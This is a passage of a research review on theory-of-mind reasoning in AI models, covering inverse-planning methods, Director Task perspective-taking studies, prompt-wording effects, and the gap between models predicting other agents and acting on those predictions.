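where $a_i^t$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $u_i^t$ is what they say. GPT-4o estimates both probabilities. If Jessica knew that the magazine was elsewhere and wanted to help, she would be very unlikely to send Kevin to the cabinet. Shi and colleagues argue that this is why the method works: language models find it easier to produce a lie for someone who wants to mislead than to recognise one.

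LIMP scored 76.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model that answered directly, scored 56.4%, and people scored 93.5%. BIP-ALM scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing. LIMP was almost as good as people at judging beliefs (93.4% against 98.9%), but much worse at judging whether someone was helping or hindering (67.7% against 94.4%).

Comparing hypotheses through inverse planning added about 21 points to LIMP's score, which was 55.3% without that step. Better perception alone does not explain the improvement, since GPT-4o scored 50.6% with video frames and only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the correct list of actions.

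### Removing the hand-built parts

Both methods need people to decide in advance which mental states matter. They also take their hypotheses from the answer options, and the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing them only on multiple-choice questions.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had a language model make these decisions. AutoToM first extracts the states, actions and utterances and puts them in order. It then looks only at the latest step and proposes the simplest set of mental states that might answer the question. For each mental state, it generates a few possible values, discards the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that connect the rest. An ordinary calculation combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.

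AutoToM then decides whether the result is good enough. The utility of a model $M$ for a question $q$ is

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha |M|,$$

where $X$ is what AutoToM has extracted, $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of hidden mental states and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the utility is below −0.693, AutoToM adds a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's mind. If that does not help enough, it includes an earlier step. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693, so the standard is not high. With three hidden states, AutoToM can stop once one of two answers reaches about 67%.

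In one example, Kavya is arranging a bouquet, and the question is whether she believes her roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model did not give a clear answer. The revised model, which included her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her use of the roses, gave a 97% probability that she believes they are fresh.

Choosing variables to suit the question improves accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made AutoToM use the same structure for every question, its accuracy on MuMA-ToM fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. An early version that chose its own structures averaged 80.9% across five tests, three of them text-only, close to the 82.7% it reached when people specified the structures.

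*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents thought tracing, a method for text that tracks four hypotheses about what a character may be thinking as a story unfolds. At each step, a language model infers what the character perceived and updates the hypotheses. It then rates how likely the character's next action would be under each one, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method uses these ratings to weight the hypotheses, drops those with low weights, duplicates those with high weights and rewords them if they become too similar. Finally, it writes a summary of the character's thoughts at each step, which a model reads with the story before answering.

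On 200 MMToM-QA questions without video, thought tracing followed by a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.5% to 69.0%. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 93.1% on questions about beliefs, but only from 39.8% to 42.9% on questions about goals. A typical error was to assume that a person who kept coming across an object was looking for it. Inverse planning, which assumes a rational agent, gives the opposite answer because someone who wanted the object would have taken it.

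The probabilities were not always the most important part of thought tracing. On a reworded version of ToMi, GPT-4o lost 16.2 points when Kim and colleagues removed the step that works out what the character perceived, but only 4.2 when they gave every hypothesis the same weight. On MMToM-QA, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2 points without the perception step and 9 with equal weights.

### Keeping track of who could know what

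A probabilistic model can still infer the wrong mental state if it uses facts that the character never learned. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, added a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard. Their method, PIP-ToM, uses an event only if the character had access to it, the source is suitable and the event bears on the mental state being inferred. For example, Jessica's advice is evidence about her intentions and gives Kevin a reason to look in the cabinet, but it does not establish that the magazine is there.

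Liao and colleagues tested the records on 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM, a text test, varying where an object went and who saw it move. When the character had missed the move, the records raised accuracy on the character's belief from 22% to 99%. Accuracy on the object's real location was 100% with or without the records, so the version without them often answered as if the character knew that location too.

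PIP-ToM has the highest scores with GPT-4o on both household tests:

| Method | Language model | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from text merged with video | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| BIP-ALM | LLaMA 2 | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| LIMP | GPT-4o | – | 76.6% |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| People | – | 93.0% | 93.5% |

AutoToM's 83.0% comes from a later version, up from 75.5% in the first. PIP-ToM's scores may partly reflect how well its design fits these tests. It sorts answers by type of claim, such as beliefs, social goals and beliefs about another person's goal, which are also MuMA-ToM's question categories. Without this sorting, its accuracy on social goals fell from 84.3% to 67.7%.

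The model that Zhong and colleagues trained on questions from the two tests did about as well as AutoToM, which was not trained on them. Reasoning models are also strong competitors. On the text questions that Kim and colleagues used, o1 scored 76.5%, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o with thought tracing. Much of inverse planning's advantage in the table is therefore over GPT-4o answering without a chain of thought.

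### What the probabilities are worth

These methods make it easier to see where an answer came from. If AutoToM answers that Kavya thinks the roses are fresh, a reader can check which hypotheses it considered and the probability it gave to each. The answer is calculated from those probabilities, whereas an ordinary chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer. But the individual probabilities still come from the language model, which may give no reason for rating an action as likely. Thought tracing offers less assurance, since the model's final answer need not depend on the summary it is given.

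The probabilities can also make a conclusion look more certain than the evidence supports. In one MMToM-QA example, Mark is looking for a salmon, has opened the stove and four cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM gives a probability of 99.8% that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave. But the only alternative in the question is that he thinks it is not there. He may have no idea where the salmon is and be checking one container after another, which would explain his actions just as well. The 99.8% indicates which of the two options fits better, but it doesn't measure how sure one should be about what Mark thinks.

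On simpler problems, the probabilities seem more meaningful. Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM's judgements with people's in two older psychological experiments, in which an agent moves around a simple map towards an object or a food truck. They report that its confidence resembled people's.

Inverse planning also depends on how rational people are assumed to be. In the kitchen example, the woman had a 5% chance of leaving the crisps if she wanted them. If people are distracted or change their minds often enough to raise this to 20%, the probability that she wants juice falls from 82% to 54%. The household tests are a weak check on this assumption, because programs generated nearly all the behaviour. In MuMA-ToM, a planning program chose the characters' actions, so inverse planning has to reverse a process much like the one it assumes.

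Errors in reading the video are another problem, since the calculation treats the extracted actions as facts. LIMP's vision model sometimes produced a description of a person taking something from the fridge when they had only opened and closed it. Such an error would reverse the conclusion about the woman at the cabinet. LIMP can use context to correct some mistakes, for example by inferring from the text that an unidentified object is juice. This raised the accuracy of its action descriptions from 54.4% to 86.6%, but still left more than one in eight wrong.

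The methods are also slow. The first version of AutoToM made about 31 language model calls and used 14,400 tokens per MMToM-QA question. Including every step of the video, instead of starting with the last one, would have taken 117 calls and four times as many tokens for a gain of only one point.

### Training a model to do the inference itself

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved the slow calculation into training. Their model watches someone act and writes several hypotheses $m_i$ about the person's mental state, each with a probability $q_i$. It needs no labels for what the person really thought, because its reward depends on how well the hypotheses explain the actions:

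$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big(P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first sum rewards plausible hypotheses that make the actions likely, and the second rewards the model for not becoming certain too early. For a fixed list of hypotheses, the probabilities given by Bayes' rule maximize the total reward. In the kitchen example, after the woman opens the cabinet, the probabilities in the table give a reward of −0.90, while complete certainty that she wants crisps and thinks they are in the cabinet gives −1.13.

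After training, the model produces its hypotheses and probabilities in a single response. On MMToM-QA and a grid-world test, MindZero made small models 1.7 to 2.5 times as accurate. It also beat AutoToM and thought tracing while using much less computation. All the methods received text that already combined the video and the description for MMToM-QA, but the trained models worked from images in the grid world.

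Another test gave the inferred goals to a simulated helper that fetches things for someone. In the household version, the helper also worked from text. MindZero with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sped up the tasks by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training, 9.4% for GPT-5.2 and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two larger models had to answer without extended reasoning because the helper needed to react quickly. In the grid world, they gave no speed-up because their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept turning round.

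MindZero's speed-up in the household depended partly on keeping several hypotheses, because a helper that commits early to the wrong goal wastes time fetching the wrong things. The speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when MindZero kept only one hypothesis at a time, and to 5.2% without the reward for staying uncertain.

MindZero's advantage over Gemini disappeared with real people. Twelve participants each controlled the main character in four household tasks. They finished 19.7% faster with MindZero's help and 23.4% faster with Gemini's. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference.

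## Why can a model report another person's view and then act from its own?

Multimodal models can often say correctly which objects another person sees and then, when that person asks for one, choose an object the person can't see. In the largest experiment on this, many models did so because they took a request for "the largest block" to mean the largest block in their own view. Adding one sentence about what the other person knows almost removed the contradiction. Misreading the request does not explain every failure. Some older models made the same error when the instructions left less room for misinterpretation, and others misjudged what the person could see.

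### The Director Task

Psychologists study this error with the Director Task. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated two people on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. The director, an assistant following a script, told the participant which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the participant could see inside. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles, the smallest in a closed slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", he must have meant the smaller of the two he could see. A participant who reached for the smallest of the three made an egocentric error.

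Adults reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials. They sometimes stopped in time, but in 17% of trials they moved it. They never reached for the closed slot when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. In a second experiment participants put the objects into the closed slots themselves, so they knew which ones the director could not see, and they still moved the hidden object in 15% of trials. In the first experiment, participants' eyes landed on the hidden object more than half a second before the right one, on average. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes start from their own view and then correct it using what they know about the other person. Later attempts to make the director's perspective more obvious, for example by giving the director a false belief about the hidden object, did not reduce the errors, according to *Why are listeners sometimes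 (but not always) egocentric?*

Children make the error more often than adults. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the task in which children with an average age of six reached for the hidden object 52% of the time and adults 24%.

In *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) gave a computer version of the director task to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. Before the test, every participant correctly named an object that only she could see and one that the director could see too. Many in every age group still often failed to use this knowledge when they followed his instructions. They made far fewer errors when there was no director and they only had to ignore objects in slots with a grey background. Participants aged 14 to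 17 followed the grey-slot rule as well as adults did, but they seemed to make more errors than adults with the director. In people too, therefore, knowing what someone sees is partly separate from using that knowledge.

Rubio Fernandez (2017), however, questioned whether the task tests theory of mind or just selective attention. People can also refer to things they can't see, as when someone asks for the big pan from a closed cupboard. Keysar and colleagues excluded this possibility by making clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game. Tests for models do not always include this rule.

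### Views from other angles

The Director Task usually needs only level-1 perspective-taking, which means working out what the director can see. Level 2 means working out how it looks to him, and models had severe problems with this in 2024. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models. All of them beat chance at identifying people's intentions in pictures, but none beat chance at choosing how a group of cans looked to a doll on another side of the table. Larger models were better with intentions but no better with viewpoints. Gao and colleagues point out that the viewpoint scores were below chance, as one would expect if the models chose their own view.

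*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how this depends on the angle between the two views. Its Rotating Figure Task adapts the figure-and-numeral experiment by Surtees and colleagues. The picture shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. At 0 degrees, the person faces the top of the picture and shares the viewer's orientation. At 180 degrees, the person faces the bottom. An arrow marks the person's line of sight, because models had trouble judging it in a pilot.

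The researchers tested four OpenAI models, of which o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. These are the results for level 2:

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| | GPT-4o | 32% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| | o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
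| | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| | o4-mini | 87% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

GPT-4o's scores on left and right show a typical egocentric pattern. Guessing would give 50%, but at the largest angles the model was right only 19% of the time, so it must usually have named the side as it appears in the picture. The reasoning models did best when the views were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and worse in between.

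Prunty and colleagues think that these models apply a swapping rule. If the person faces the opposite way, everything on the person's left is on the right of the picture, and a 6 looks like a 9. A model can get the answer by swapping one word or symbol for the other. But if the person faces the right edge of the picture, the person's left is towards the top. Swapping left and right does not help, so the model has to rotate the scene. For people, by contrast, difficulty increases with the angle.

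The evidence for the rule is stronger for symbols than for sides, because o3 never scored far above chance on sides. Some errors may also come from misreading the direction of the person's gaze, since o3 and o4-mini correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person only 70% to 72% of the time, even with the arrow. But those wall-colour errors were concentrated where the person faced a corner of the room, at 45 and 135 degrees. These angles lie on the boundaries between the ranges in the table, so the errors should lower the scores in the ranges at both ends as well as in the middle.

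The models may also have applied the rule when they didn't need to. In a control test, GPT-4o and o4-mini correctly identified about 90% of upright symbols, but they got only 32% and 45% right, respectively, when the person's view was nearly the same as theirs. The instructions included a warning that a 6 can look like a 9 from another angle, which may have encouraged unnecessary swaps.

When the room contained two symbols and the models had to say which one the person saw on a given side, all four scored 75% to 80% at the smallest angles. At the largest, the two GPT-4o models fell to 2% and the reasoning models to about 30%.

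Prunty and colleagues also ran a Director Task with a four-by-four grid. In one example, the director asks for the rightmost plain blue item of clothing from his own point of view. His right is the viewer's left, but the leftmost such item from the viewer's side is hidden from him, so the correct answer is the next one along. On instructions that used such position words from the director's point of view, o3's estimated accuracy was 97% when no hidden object fitted the description and 37% when one did. For o4-mini, it fell from 66% to 17%.

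The pattern was similar when the models received the grid as text with the blocked cells marked, so poor vision cannot explain most of it. The request was also fairly clear, because the instructions explained that the user had never seen the grid and did not know where the items were. The user could hardly have meant a hidden object. These results are good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 failed to use the other person's view.

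### Nine models and twelve scenes

Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) tested nine newer models with simpler pictures. In one scene, a small, a medium and a large block sit on a table, and a partition hides the large one from a director on the far side. When the director says "move the largest block to the right", the correct answer is the medium block.

The researchers used three separate prompts for each of 12 scenes: one asked which blocks the director could see, one asked which block to move, and one asked both questions in that order. They ran every prompt three times, without a chain of thought. The table gives the number of scenes that each model got right:

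| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after the question about seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

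Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 12 of the 13 correct answers about which block to move. The nine models chose the hidden block 78% of the time. The models understood the words "largest" and "smallest". When the researchers removed the partition, or put the director on the model's side of the table, the seven models they retested identified the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. Adding a fourth block made little difference, so the number of things to keep track of was probably not the problem.

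Asking the models about the director's view first helped six of them considerably, but not GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. Those two could usually say what the director saw when that was the only question, but they almost never used that information.

Zhang and colleagues compare the models with people by subtracting the score for moving from the score for seeing. The gap is 59 points for the models, about 44 for adults and 59 to 72 for children and adolescents, and they describe the models' profile as childlike. But the gap can mislead. Kimi K2.6 chose no correct block, and its gap of 42 points is close to that of adults only because it was also often wrong about what the director saw. The share of hidden blocks chosen is easier to interpret. At 78%, it is far above the 15% to 17% of trials in which adults in the original experiments moved the hidden object.

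### Triangles that coax and chase

The same nine models described short silent animations of two triangles, a test developed by Uta Frith, Francesca Happé and others. In some clips one triangle tricks or persuades the other, in some it chases or follows, and in the rest both drift at random. Adults usually describe the first kind with words such as "coaxing". Since the triangles have no faces and say nothing, the viewer has to infer any intentions from how they move.

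Three language models rated each description for how much intention it attributed to the triangles (0 to 5) and how well it fitted the clip (0 to 3). On the clips of persuasion and trickery, the models averaged 2.31 and 0.94. The published averages are 4.3 and 1.7 for typically developing adults, and 2.9 and 0.5 for autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues treat each pair of scores as a point and calculate the distance between the models' point and each group's:

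$$d = \sqrt{(I_{\text{models}} - I_{\text{people}})^2 + (A_{\text{models}} - A_{\text{people}})^2},$$

where $I$ is the intention score and $A$ is the score for fit. The distance is 2.13 to the typically developing adults and 0.73 to the autistic adults. All nine models were closer to the second group, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, so its perfect score on the Director Task did not carry over.

The comparison is only descriptive and doesn't show whether models and autistic people think alike. The models attributed less intention than the autistic adults did, but their descriptions fitted the clips better. People also watched the animations, whereas the models received 16 numbered still frames in a single image. With numbered frames, five models attributed the most intention to the clips of persuasion, less to those of chasing and the least to random movement, but none did so when the numbers were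 removed. The models therefore fell short partly because they had difficulty working out the order of the frames.

The ratings are another weakness. Human judges had scored the people's descriptions, but nobody checked the language models' ratings of these particular descriptions against human ones. There were also only four clips of each kind.

A further control suggests that the models relied little on movement. When the researchers reversed the frames for four of the models, the scores hardly changed. With just one frame, the average intention score for the clips of persuasion fell from 2.65 to 1.96, so much of the score did not depend on movement. The triangle clips are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can read intention from motion.

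### When the question changes the action

Many tests ask a model what someone sees or knows and then ask it to act. If the report is right and the action is wrong, researchers usually conclude that the model had the information and did not use it. The unstated assumption is that asking for the report does not affect the action. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption.

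Their 160 scenes (October 2026) show three or four numbered blocks, with a partition that hides the largest from a director. The basic prompt asks which blocks the director can see. It then reports that the director says "move the largest block" and asks, "Which number will you move?" A second version is identical except that it leaves out the question about the director's view. The effect of that question is the difference

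$$\Delta = P(\text{hidden block} \mid \text{question}) - P(\text{hidden block} \mid \text{no question}).$$

Each model answered each version 800 times, five times per scene, at a medium reasoning setting. The table gives the share of replies that chose the hidden block:

| Model | Without the question | With the question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 |
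| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | +46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | +88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | +77.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | +41.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | +16.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | −0.4 |

The question made six GPT models and Qwen much more likely to choose the hidden block, but had no detectable effect on Grok or Muse Glimmer. The GPT models' reports were right in roughly nine out of ten replies. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the correct block 91% of the time without the question, so it would be a mistake to conclude from its right-hand results alone that it can't use the director's view.

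Guo and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' choices by at most 5.4 points, so answering any extra question was not enough to produce the effect. On four models, asking which blocks the director could see raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than listing those blocks did, so information about the director's view was not enough either. The models were not just confusing size with the number painted on a block, because the effect also appeared when the hidden block did not have the highest number.

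The question raised hidden-block choices by 19 to 63 points on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol even when it came after the request and the model wrote its report after choosing. A model has the whole prompt before it answers, so a later question can affect how it interprets an earlier request.

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies. The question can't have raised its error rate by more than 0.25 percentage points. It might have lowered the rate, but the researchers can't tell because they never tested the model without the question.

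### How the models read the request

The wording of the request had a large effect. The next table shows how often the GPT models chose the hidden block under four wordings, always with the question about the director's view. The researchers ran all four wordings together in a separate batch, so the third column differs slightly from the earlier results.

| Model | "Which number does the director mean?" | "Which number does the director want you to move?" | "Which number will you move?" | "Which number is on the block that you will move?" |
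|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 2% | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1% | 1% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 15% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2% | 44% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11% | 63% | 77% | 81% |

If the director refers only to what he can see, all four wordings should lead to the same block. The models chose the hidden block least often when asked what the director meant and most often when asked about their own action. They reported what he could see about as accurately in both cases, so the wording must have affected how they used that information, not whether they had it.

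Guo and colleagues explain this with a finding from survey research. When people answer a question about their relationship and then one about their life as a whole, they may leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it. A model that has just answered a question about the director's view might likewise take the next question to be about its own view. This fits the small effect on the question of what the director means, because that question is clearly still about him.

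GPT-5.6 Terra's hidden-block choices fell from 92% to 6% when the researchers asked which blocks the director knew about instead of which he could see. This fits less well with the idea that covering his perspective once is all that matters, because both questions are about him. Perhaps asking what he knew made the model more likely to take into account that he didn't know the hidden block existed. But GPT-6 Sol and the two Luna models still chose the block in 36% to 47% of the replies in which they had correctly left it out of what he knew.

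The GPT models do not show their reasoning, but Qwen and Muse Glimmer do. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify 4,800 reasoning traces by the rule each used to choose a block. Two people who did not know the hypotheses also classified 36 of the traces. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36, and the other agreed on 34.

Qwen chose the largest block in its own view in 39% of its traces with the question and 12% without it. In one of the traces with the question, it wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks". With the question, Qwen chose a hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those traces it wrote that the director could not see the block. Without the question, it chose a hidden block 199 times. In 114 of those traces it wrote, incorrectly, that the director could see the block, and in 83 it did not mention whether the director could see it. To the extent that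 the traces reflect what produced the answers, the same wrong action had different causes in the two conditions.

Muse Glimmer's errors were different: it mostly acted consistently on a mistaken view of the scene. In 160 of its 163 hidden-block choices with the question, its trace described the block as visible to the director. Its reports were right only 65% of the time. A prompt that clarifies the request should therefore not help it much.

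### One added sentence

The basic prompt explained when the director could see a block, but not what he knew or which blocks his words could refer to. A model could reasonably assume that he knew about the hidden block and wanted it. Guo and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying that the director did not know about blocks he could not see, and so referred only to blocks he could see.

Before the change, the GPT models correctly reported the director's view but still chose the hidden block in between 11% and 83% of replies. Afterwards, every model that received the sentence did this in fewer than 1% of replies. Asking about the director's view now made almost no difference to the choices of the three GPT models that the researchers checked. Muse Glimmer still chose the hidden block 18% of the time, always after wrongly reporting that the director could see it.

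Both parts of the sentence seem to matter. Up to 16% of replies still contained the contradiction when the sentence included only the part about the director's knowledge, and up to 11% did when it included only the part about his words. Adding a sentence about how the picture was made also reduced the contradiction rate by 13 points on GPT-6 Luna, so this model's answers depend partly on details irrelevant to the task.

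Removing the contradiction did not make every answer correct. With the added sentence, the GPT models chose the correct block in 53% to 96% of replies. In most of the remaining errors, they chose the visible block with the highest number painted on it, as if "largest" referred to the number. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70% with both the question and the added sentence, compared with 91% with neither.

### Why did asking help in one study and hurt in the other?

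Both studies tested GPT-5.5, with opposite results. In the scenes by Zhang and colleagues, asking what the director saw raised the model's correct choices from 0 to 10 out of 12. In those by Guo and colleagues, asking this lowered correct choices from 93% to 80%. Unless OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 between the studies, the effect therefore depends on more than the model.

The two studies used different wording and different scenes, with blocks that had letters and colours in one and digits in the other. Guo and colleagues say their data cannot show which of these differences matters.

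Reasoning may also matter. Zhang and colleagues ran the models without a chain of thought, so the question about the director's view may have been a model's only chance to work out that view before choosing a block. Guo and colleagues let the models reason first. A model that works out the view anyway gains little from the question, but the question can still change how it interprets the request. Reasoning first would also explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better in the second study before being asked about the director's view. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the amount of reasoning.

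Zhang and colleagues asked about seeing and moving in separate prompts, so the effect of asking can't explain the 12.0% in their results. The models may still have misunderstood whose "largest block" the director meant, which the added sentence could test. Tests that ask for a report and an action together, including some versions of the text test SimpleToM and some interactive tests, lack a comparison that asks for the same action without the report.

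Studies of people may need that comparison too. During practice, Dumontheil and colleagues had every participant say what the director could and could not see, and nobody has tested whether such a question changes what people then do. For models, researchers could test the explanation directly by running both sets of scenes with and without reasoning, and with the question before the request, after it or not at all. If the question helps by giving a model room to work out the director's view, asking it after the request should not help models that don't reason, because they will already have chosen a block.

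## Do models use what they infer when they interact with others?

Models often don't use what they infer about others when they interact with them. In some tests, a model predicts its partner's next move almost perfectly but then ignores the prediction when it plays, or has a fact that its teammates need but doesn't send it in time. However, some of these failures have little to do with understanding others, and the design of the tests accounts for part of the measured gap between what models infer and what they do. Most of the evidence comes from text, and the main test with images covers only small open models.

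The Director Task requires a single choice, and in tests such as SoMi-ToM, a model answers questions about an interaction without taking part in it. In several newer tests, a model responds to a partner over many rounds.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they measure only prediction. Psychologists can usually assume that people will act on what they expect a partner to do, but they can't safely assume this about models.

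Riemer and colleagues define the error in literal theory of mind over $T$ rounds as

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\ldots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1,\ldots,\hat{a}_T)\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the partner's actual actions, $\hat{a}$ for the model's predictions and $D$ for a measure of the difference between them. The function $\phi$ allows predictions about something more abstract than actions, such as goals or beliefs. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is the reward a player misses compared with the best response to this particular partner:

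$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best response would have earned.

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always plays Rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing Paper every time earns 100 points. If the model predicts "Rock" in 97 rounds, its literal error is 3%. But if it plays Paper 60 times, Rock 25 times and Scissors 15 times, it earns 60 − 15 = 45 points. That is 55 fewer than the maximum, a regret of 0.55 per round. A player who picks moves at random has an expected regret of 1 per round. Random play is safe against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it doesn't take advantage of a predictable one.

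These invented numbers are close to the real ones for Mixtral 8x7B, one of the open text-only models in the study. Each player faced partners who always repeated the same move:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had countered its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
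| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 played almost at random, although its predictions would have let it win nearly every round. The DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason, played well but predicted badly. It adapted less well to less predictable partners, and its regret rose to 0.91 against a tit-for-tat-style partner whose moves depended on the model's own.

The high prediction scores may be weak evidence that models understand their partners. After many rounds, the prompt contains a long list of identical moves, and a model trained to continue text can write "Rock" again without representing a partner. The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers obtain the prediction. Mixtral was right 96.7% of the time when they used its next-word probabilities, 59.6% when it had to answer a question, and 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it reasoned before answering.

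Good play is equally weak evidence that a player understands its partner's mind, because the learning program in the last row plays well with only a table of past moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this and define theory of mind by what a player can do, whether or not it has an explicit model of its partner.

### What Mary knows and what she will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in 1,147 written stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions:

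- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Guessing would score 50% on each. For three of the 21 models, the table also shows what happened when the prompt for the later questions included the first question and the model's own answer to it:

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | With its first answer | Judging the act | With its first answer |
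|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | – | 65.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | – | 40.0% | – |

The model could work out everything in the reminder for itself, but the reminder does indicate that Mary's knowledge matters. A plain instruction to think step by step helped GPT-4o less, raising its accuracy in predicting what people will do to 62.8%. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour could not see the snake. When the prompt combined the reminder with an instruction to think about what each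 person is aware of, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% over the three questions.

The answer key probably exaggerates the gap between the first and last questions. In every story the character is unaware of the problem and acts reasonably, so a model that tends to answer "no" will do well on awareness and badly on judgement. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, shows signs of this tendency. It scored 91.8% on awareness, far above the 62.1% of the larger Llama-3.2-3B, but only 22.1% on predicting what people will do. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question, and the three models they tested stayed below 30%, but this does not rule out a general tendency to disapprove. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mould would help test for one.

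The question about what Mary will do is better evidence because its options are two actions rather than "yes" and "no". The five models in the table were still 24 to 46 points less accurate on it than on the awareness question. Recalling the first answer helped in SimpleToM, whereas asking about the director's view made some GPT models choose the wrong block more often. Nobody has repeated SimpleToM with pictures.

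### A hidden reward

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested multimodal models with a game called MOSAIC. Two agents are in a simulated room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, Marie, knows which box it is in, and the other, the participant, does not. In cooperative mode, Marie should help the participant find the reward, and in competitive mode, she should keep the participant from finding it.

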